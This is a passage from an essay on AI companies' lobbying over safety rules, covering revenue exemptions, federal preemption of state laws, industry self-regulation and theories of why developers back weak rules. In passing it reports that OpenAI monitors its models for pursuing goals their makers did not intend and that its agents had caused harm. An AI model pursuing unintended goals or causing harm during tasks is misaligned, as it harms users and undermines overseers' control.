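Without the exemption, the rule is a thousand times heavier for the small developer and could force it out of the market. The exemption means that only the large developer pays. A company that wanted to raise small rivals' costs would oppose the exemption, but Lehane asked for it, writing that frontier rules should cover a handful of rich laboratories and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers who work far from the frontier.

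The exemption does not help a company that is about to outgrow it. A developer whose revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million takes on the full $5 million cost, which equals a quarter of its added revenue. It then spends about 1 percent of its revenue on compliance, nearly a hundred times the share that the $50 billion company spends. It is also more likely than a tiny start-up to threaten the leaders. It might slow its growth to stay exempt, as some listed companies appear to have done to avoid section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

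A fixed computing limit will also cover more developers as chips improve. If the price of computing halves every two years, the $56 million training run will cost less than $2 million after ten years. Legislators may not update the limit, as the old $10,000 threshold for cash reports shows. In that case, OpenAI could let the burden on small rivals grow without lobbying for it, simply by not supporting a higher limit.

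Thomas (2026), a law student who has worked at technology start-ups, is less concerned. He points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing, so compliance costs are not much of a barrier. The $5 million in the example adds half a percent to $1 billion of computing. His argument is persuasive for companies trying to build the most powerful models, but not for those that cross a threshold by accident or build cheaper models with older methods.

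Revenue is also a poor guide to how much a rule burdens developers of open-weight models. These developers publish the numbers that make up a trained model for anyone to download and run. They cannot monitor how others use the model or withdraw copies already downloaded, whereas OpenAI can monitor ChatGPT and disable accounts. A duty to monitor users could therefore be impossible for an open developer to meet, even if a closed developer could meet it easily. Lehane said frontier rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and OpenAI signed a letter supporting open models. Whether OpenAI is committed to that position will depend on which monitoring duties it supports.

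Lehane also wanted a law requiring developers to monitor their models for signs that they are pursuing goals in ways their makers did not intend. OpenAI had recently expanded such monitoring. A rule that requires what one company already does will cost that company less than it costs its competitors. But OpenAI may have learned from its own accidents that the monitoring is necessary.

### One federal law in place of many state laws

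Large AI companies have more consistently wanted relief from state laws. Federal preemption would provide it by replacing state laws with a national law on the same subject. Frontier developers would then have one set of rules to follow, and states could no longer impose stricter ones. Small developers exempt from both the state and national laws would gain little.

The technology industry first sought broad federal preemption of state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes this history. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, estimated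 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, an estimate that depends on the association's own assumptions.

In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a draft bill that paired preemption with an audit requirement that auditors might want. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups objected, and 203 state lawmakers wrote to oppose the freeze. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*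 (2026).

The same two House members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act the next month. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. If courts read "developers" broadly, a company below the computing limit might be subject to neither the federal law nor any new state law on these subjects.

After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan proposed changing the bill to "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Obernolte had not agreed to the change, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The change would keep a national minimum but remove most of what companies hoped to gain from a single standard. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring finds bipartisan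 support for frontier safety bills but expects divided government to make the passage of any law uncertain.

Opponents of a rule can form a constituency too. Companies and their allies have also opposed state laws one at a time, with mixed results. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. The state rewrote the act before a court ruled, and the privacy group EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In Connecticut, the governor signed a broad AI law although the trade group CCIA asked for a veto.

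### Letting companies write the rules under supervision

Thomas proposes that AI companies regulate each other, as American stockbrokers do. Every brokerage must join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body with more than 3,000 member firms and an industry-funded budget of $1.3 billion. FINRA writes and enforces rules, which the SEC can reject. A majority of its directors must come from outside the industry.

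For AI, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require frontier developers to join one body, probably the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association that already includes most of them. Each company would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors. If a new model scored above a set limit on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to pass further safety tests before release. The body could fine a developer that skipped these tests or suspend its model. Small rule changes could take effect at once, but the government could still undo them.

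Compulsory membership would keep a careful developer from losing customers to one that tests less. Antitrust law may stop the companies from agreeing on longer tests by themselves. The companies' engineers would also help write rules that government staff might find too technical to draft alone.

The companies would control many of the details Yandle warned about, through the kind of continuous cooperation he criticized. FINRA has thousands of members with different interests, but an AI body might have a dozen. If they all wanted an easier test, the independent directors and the agency would have to notice and refuse. Thomas would add protections for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. R Street would prefer several private bodies and insurers to compete to provide rules without a legal mandate. That would stop any one body from controlling entry, but a careless developer could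 decline to join any.

### Weak rules as protection against strong ones

Several explanations could account for the companies' behavior. They predict different things, so the record can help choose between them.

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can use safety work to influence the law. They build on a 2003 article by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who distinguished between avoiding a law and changing it. File-sharing services tried to avoid copyright law through their software's design. A company that develops its own safety tests can change future law by becoming the authority on what counts as safe. It can then tell legislators that the science is too young for binding rules and offer voluntary standards in the meantime. Amodei made a similar argument about SB 1047 in 2024, saying the immaturity of AI evaluation was a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively,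 too early".

Yew and Judge's argument is about how the safety work affects the law, and they do not claim that the work is useless. A technique can protect people and also help its maker avoid regulation. Amodei was right that evaluation was immature, since the most thorough audits that Brundage and colleagues describe were still not feasible in 2026.

AI Now puts more weight on timing. It says companies claimed to want regulation in 2023, mostly supported voluntary and industry-led measures, and fought SB 1047 when a binding law came close. R Street wants less regulation and AI Now wants more, but R Street suggests a similar motive. It says companies enter the debate partly because they expect harsher rules if they stay out. Chemical companies also feared that harsher rules might follow their security program.

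If companies support weak rules to prevent strong ones, one would expect them to favor tests that cannot stop a product and to ask for federal preemption of state laws in return. OpenAI did both in June 2026. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the company wanted a federal center to test the most capable models and recommend changes, but not to approve or block their release. It also wanted federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. In early 2025, when the new administration opposed regulation, OpenAI had put less emphasis on oversight of any kind, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI*.

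OpenAI's September statement fits less well with the theory that the company only wants weak rules. In it, OpenAI called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, and said that aligning state laws should not mean freezing them. If the company supported a specific bill with the power to slow or stop development, that would be strong evidence against the theory. But at the end of the month, AI executives endorsed a federal approach that favored self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

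### Licensing, lawsuits and sincere concern

The theory of raising rivals' costs predicts that large companies will support licensing and resist exemptions for small ones. Altman's 2023 request for licensing fits the first prediction, but little that OpenAI has done since then fits either.

In June 2026, the leading developers also learned that licensing could hold back their best products. An executive order set up testing that was officially voluntary, but the government withdrew public access to Anthropic's model Fable and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* calls this licensing in practice and says nobody, including the officials in charge, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The arrangement also gave the developers a reason to want a clear law, since with a published standard they would at least know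 when they could sell.

Companies might instead support audits as protection from lawsuits. If so, they should be most enthusiastic about a law that gives certified developers immunity, but OpenAI endorsed SB 813 after the bill had lost its immunity clause. The smaller advantage that an audit still offers in court may have been part of the reason for OpenAI's support, but there is no direct evidence of this.

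A sincerely worried company should be willing to make sacrifices, and should ask for stricter rules as the danger grows. Anthropic's support for Public First is the best evidence of this, because the money could have gone to research or to candidates who wanted fewer rules. However, the support also helps Anthropic market itself as the careful choice. OpenAI's explanation for its change in September is also consistent with sincere worry, since capabilities had risen and its own agents had caused harm. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is harder to explain this way, though a person can fear AI and still think a particular bill is badly written.

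No single explanation covers both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has more often supported binding rules, though it hesitated over SB 1047. OpenAI's record from 2024 to mid-2026 mostly supports the view that it wanted rules it could easily operate under.

### If the danger looked smaller

If experts concluded in 2032 that frontier models posed much less risk than they had feared, developers would probably defend yearly audits less strongly than auditors would. Dudley's point about rules that companies have already paid for applies best to equipment they buy once, whereas repealing an audit rule would save a developer money every year. Listed companies have fought section 404(b) for two decades because complying with it is a yearly cost.

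Preemption could change that calculation. If a mild federal audit law prevented states from passing stricter ones, repealing it might expose developers to several new state laws. A developer could then defend the audits for as long as it feared those laws, whatever it thought of the risk. If the federal audit costs $5 million a year and the state laws that would follow its repeal cost $12 million, the developer saves $7 million a year by keeping the audit, even if it considers the audit useless. Under floor preemption, states could pass stricter laws anyway, so this reason for defending the federal law would mostly disappear.

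OpenAI cited a jump in AI capabilities to explain why it supported bills it had once declined to endorse. By the same reasoning, evidence of lower risk could justify withdrawing that support. Doing so would be sensible, but it would also make the company an unreliable member of any coalition to keep the rules.

### The four questions for AI developers

Safety rules are an expense for AI developers, whose income does not depend on them. Large developers can bear that expense more easily than small rivals can, if the small rivals are not exempt. A law that reassured customers or investors might increase sales, but nobody has measured that effect. Investors in start-ups earn more if the rules stay light, so Andreessen's side has a financial interest as well.

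AI developers have both supported and opposed safety rules. OpenAI lobbied against binding rules in Europe and California and later asked Congress to adopt them, while its president helped fund candidates who favored light regulation. Anthropic paid for campaigns for stricter rules. These actions are easier to document than anything AI auditors have done.

Those who support regulation on moral grounds include safety groups, unions and state legislators of both parties, but many of them distrust the companies. They opposed the freeze on state laws that companies wanted, even when it came with compulsory audits. This alliance is looser than the one between churches and liquor stores in Arkansas, where both sides wanted the same result from the vote.

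AI developers have not yet helped a safety rule outlast a fall in the assessed risk. In 2026 fear of AI was rising, and the companies' support for rules rose with it. The revised FRONTIER Act may test their motives before the assessed risk falls. If developers keep supporting federal audits after Congress removes their protection from stricter state laws, it will be much harder to argue that they only wanted weak rules.
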